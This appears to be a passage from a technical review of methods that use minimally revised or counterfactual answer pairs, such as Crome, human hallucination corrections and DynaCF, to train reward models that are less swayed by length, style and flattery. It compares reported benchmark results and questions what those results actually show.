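In classification, pooling seeds with their revisions reduces the weight of unedited words. The Bradley-Terry formula, however, uses only the difference between two scores, so in the simple model an unedited feature cancels out and its weight doesn't change. Incomplete edits should therefore do less harm to a reward model, which doesn't unlearn the qualities the editor left alone. But minimal revisions also do little to remove a preference for length already learned from ordinary pairs. Removing it takes pairs that differ in length and are labeled as ties, or pairs in which the longer answer loses.

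### One answer and its revision

In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered, and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revised the answer.

| Original answer | Revision |
|---|---|
| Paris accounts for "only 2 out of 5 restaurants" | Paris accounts for 3 of the 5 |
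| A later sentence gives the correct count of 3 | The later sentence also gives the share, 60 percent |
| No comment on Paris itself | Mentions the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" |
| Ends by asking the user to rate the relevance | Ends with another statement that the example is relevant |

GPT-4-turbo's revision corrects the wrong count and keeps the outline of the original, but it also adds a remark about Paris and drops the closing question. A reward model could therefore learn from this pair that such remarks improve an answer. If GPT-4-turbo had changed nothing but the count, only the correction could have explained the label. A separately written answer might also have differed in format, tone or length.

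### Causal rubrics step by step

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method designed to change one quality at a time. It starts with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers.

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, reads a question and its two answers and lists five attributes that should decide between them. For a question about the causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
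2. For each attribute, it describes five features that would raise or lower an answer's quality, such as an explanation of how gases trap heat.
3. It rewrites the better answer to be worse on one attribute, and the worse answer to be better on one attribute. Five attributes give ten rewrites per pair.
4. A language model checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute substantially and left the others alone.
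5. The researchers attach an unrelated question to pairs of answers and label these pairs as ties.
6. A reward model trained on the original pairs predicts the new labels. The researchers keep a pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, with a tie counting as 0.5.

The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original one. For a tie with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

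−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (One version of the formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would push the scores apart.)

The ties penalise a model that gives bullet points a bonus even when neither answer addresses the question. But a model could fit them by checking relevance first and still favour bullet points among relevant answers. The researchers themselves say the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

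The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of reward models trained with Crome, with ordinary training, and with RRM, a 2024 method that adds answers written for other questions instead of rewriting answers. All the models are built on Gemma-2-9B-IT with the Bradley-Terry formula. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs on several subjects, and reWordBench alters those pairs in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos.

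| Test | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| – Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| – Difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| – Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| – Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |

As with many classifiers, accuracy falls slightly on the original source and rises elsewhere. Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, and Crome does worse on difficult chat questions. When the reward model read both answers together and picked one, Crome's lead was larger, at 5.3 points on RewardBench and 8.0 on reWordBench.

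RRM's training set is about the same size, so extra data doesn't explain the lead over RRM. It might explain the lead over ordinary training, because the researchers did not train a model on 3.5 times as many ordinary pairs. They also did not compare costs, though they acknowledge that the rewriting could be expensive at a large scale.

The gains may also come from what Gemini has already learned about good answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's lead over RRM in the second kind of reward model shrank to 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as evidence that the method works without a very strong rewriter, but at least half of the original lead depended on having one.

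Crome did worse when trained without ties than in every version that included them, which fits the simple model above. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style.

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers by Gemma-2-9B-IT. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45 percent of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22 percent, with ties in the rest. The answers Crome chose complied with harmful requests 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for the ordinary model. With only two answers, both figures were between 32 and 33 percent. Choosing from more answers therefore made the selected answers less safe with both models, but the increase in compliance was smaller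 with Crome.

The global warming example shows how hard it is to change only one attribute. To make the better answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how the gases cause warming, which it had also listed as part of completeness. To make the answer less concise, Gemini added a sentence about sunlight that contradicts the one before it, so the answer also became less accurate. Both rewrites passed the check. The researchers accept that isolating an attribute perfectly is difficult, but they do not measure how often a rewrite changes other attributes.

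Gemini selects five attributes suited to each question, and these cover more than most human edits do. But no person decides which attributes matter, so the method misses any important attribute that Gemini leaves out.

### Human corrections as preference pairs

Yu and colleagues had people revise answers to prompts that included images. The answers came from Muffin, a language model that can process images. Such models often hallucinate, meaning that they describe things the image doesn't show. Annotators corrected only the wrong segments of each answer. The researchers then paired each corrected answer with its original, which gave them about 1,400 pairs. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects.

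The researchers used the pairs to train Muffin directly, without a separate reward model. Their starting point was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the score

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. Yu and colleagues gave corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones. If 8 of an answer's 64 words are corrections, this raises their share of the total weight from 12.5 to 42 percent.

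In a test with 146 prompts, people found hallucinations in 74.7 percent of Muffin's answers before training and 55.5 percent afterwards. Half of this improvement came from training on ordinary questions and answers about pictures, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1 percent. Without the extra weight on corrected words, the rate was 57.5 percent, only about three more answers with hallucinations.

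For comparison, the researchers trained the model on 2,200 ordinary preference pairs from another project, in which people had only chosen the better answer. About 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as those pairs did. Corrections would therefore be better value if each cost less than about 11 times as much as a choice between two answers, but the researchers report no prices or times. The two datasets also contained different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference. A fairer test would have people correct some of Muffin's answers and rank others.

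These edits stay closer to the intended change than Gemini's rewrites, but they address only factual errors. On a benchmark of general usefulness, the trained model's score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. Each score is based on only 30 questions, so the drops may be due to chance. Such drops might also occur if the corrections taught the model to say less.

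*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) also focuses on segments, pointing out that newer training methods typically reward an answer as a whole, although the hallucinated part is often small. Meta used human revisions in developing its Llama 3.1 models, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta aimed to improve the answers, not to keep the edits small.

### Contrastive revisions by a stronger model

The equal-size comparison by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues included four ways of making pairs. In one set, GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answers, as in the restaurant example. In two others, it chose between existing answers. In the last, it wrote a new answer, which automatically counted as better than Llama's.

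The researchers trained Llama directly on each set, using DPO and several alternatives. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. "Shared words" is the number of distinct words and word pieces that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Source of the pairs | Shared words (%) | DPO (June / August) | Best method (June / August) |
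|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43.1 | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 |
| Choice between two answers by Llama | 39.1 | +0.6 / +2.7 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| Choice between answers by other models | 18.1 | −0.7 / +2.9 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| Llama's answer and a new one by GPT-4-turbo | 24.4 | −6.9 / −4.4 | +0.5 / +2.7 |

The revised pairs gave the best results, but only with one of the researchers' own methods, which separately raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. With DPO, they were no better than pairs in which GPT-4-turbo had merely chosen an answer. On AlpacaEval, a second benchmark that uses a language model as judge, choices between two of Llama's answers gave the best result.

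GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer in both sets, so the poor DPO results with its new answers show that using a strong model isn't enough. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the advantage of revisions to minimal contrast, but the edits weren't very small, since an answer and its revision shared only slightly more words than two separate answers by Llama did. Revisions may also work better because they build on Llama's own answers and so remain closer to what Llama can learn to produce.

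The researchers instructed GPT-4-turbo to improve clarity, correctness and engagement all at once, so the pairs do not show which quality mattered. They expect their findings to apply to reward models too, but they did not train one.

### Pairs against flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues started from known biases instead of desirable qualities. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. To test a reward model, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make should appear in both.

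People judged 100 such pairs for each feature. They preferred the longer answer 33.7 percent of the time, while four reward models trained on Skywork did so 60.1 percent of the time on average. The reward models also favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than people did. However, people and reward models agreed fairly well on lists, so a preference that looks like a bias in the training data can be one that people share.

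To make the training pairs, the researchers took ordinary pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer, leaving the better one unchanged. The two answers still differ in all the ways they did before, so these are not minimal pairs. The table shows how the reward models changed after further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with up to 250 additional examples. A negative number in the last column means the models disagreed with people less often. Ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

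| Feature | Change in how often models prefer it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For lists and flattery, the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did, so training against it overcorrected. The answer with the added feature loses in every pair, so the pairs could teach little except to penalise that feature. Training on ties between answers that differ only in formatting might avoid the overcorrection, but the researchers did not try it.

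The rewrites also changed more than one feature. One example lengthens a plain sentence about exercise by adding both advice on jogging and jargon such as "muscular fortification". In another, the vague version of an answer is a series of labelled headings, while the specific version is ordinary prose. Rewriting twice cannot remove these differences because they come from the instruction to add the feature.

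As in classification, the gains appeared on test examples made in much the same way as the training examples. Average scores on RewardBench, which contains no such rewrites, hardly changed. The researchers also did not compare the method with further training on the same number of ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training alone.

### Revisions as checks on ordinary pairs

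Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, did hold the training pairs constant, but they used revised answers only to decide how much weight each ordinary pair should get. Simple rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the better answer while keeping its content. If this changes the reward model's score lead, the model is probably relying on style for that pair. The pair's weight during training is

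w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the better answer's lead, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. If the lead falls from 1.2 points to 0.7 when the researchers remove the better answer's formatting, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual.

With Qwen3-4B as the reward model, accuracy rose from 69.0 to 73.1 percent on RM-Bench, a test designed to separate content from style, and from 83.2 to 85.5 percent on RewardBench. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were 2.0 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on RewardBench. The weights helped only because Liu and colleagues kept recalculating them, and weights fixed before training lowered RM-Bench accuracy to 66.4 percent.

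These gains required no additional training pairs and no language model to write the edits, though calculating the weights takes extra compute. A study of revised pairs could use this method as an inexpensive baseline, although the gains do not show that revised pairs are unnecessary. No study published by December 2026 appears to have compared a reward model trained on minimally revised pairs with one trained on ordinary pairs of equal cost. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes another alternative that separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model and leaves the answers unchanged.

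Checks on the revisions have become stricter. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training small language models to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. One model rewrites an answer to reverse the verdict, and another compares the two versions in both orders, because judges may favour an answer for its position. The pair enters the training data only if both comparisons agree with the intended labels. This check can catch wrong labels, but it doesn't detect unnecessary changes to the answer.

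*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests its rewrites for unnecessary changes. Two language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well a rewrite adds or removes one property while preserving the rest of the answer. The test covers 50 pairs of answers, and one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites. Human ratings of a larger sample would be more convincing, particularly for rewrites used as training data.
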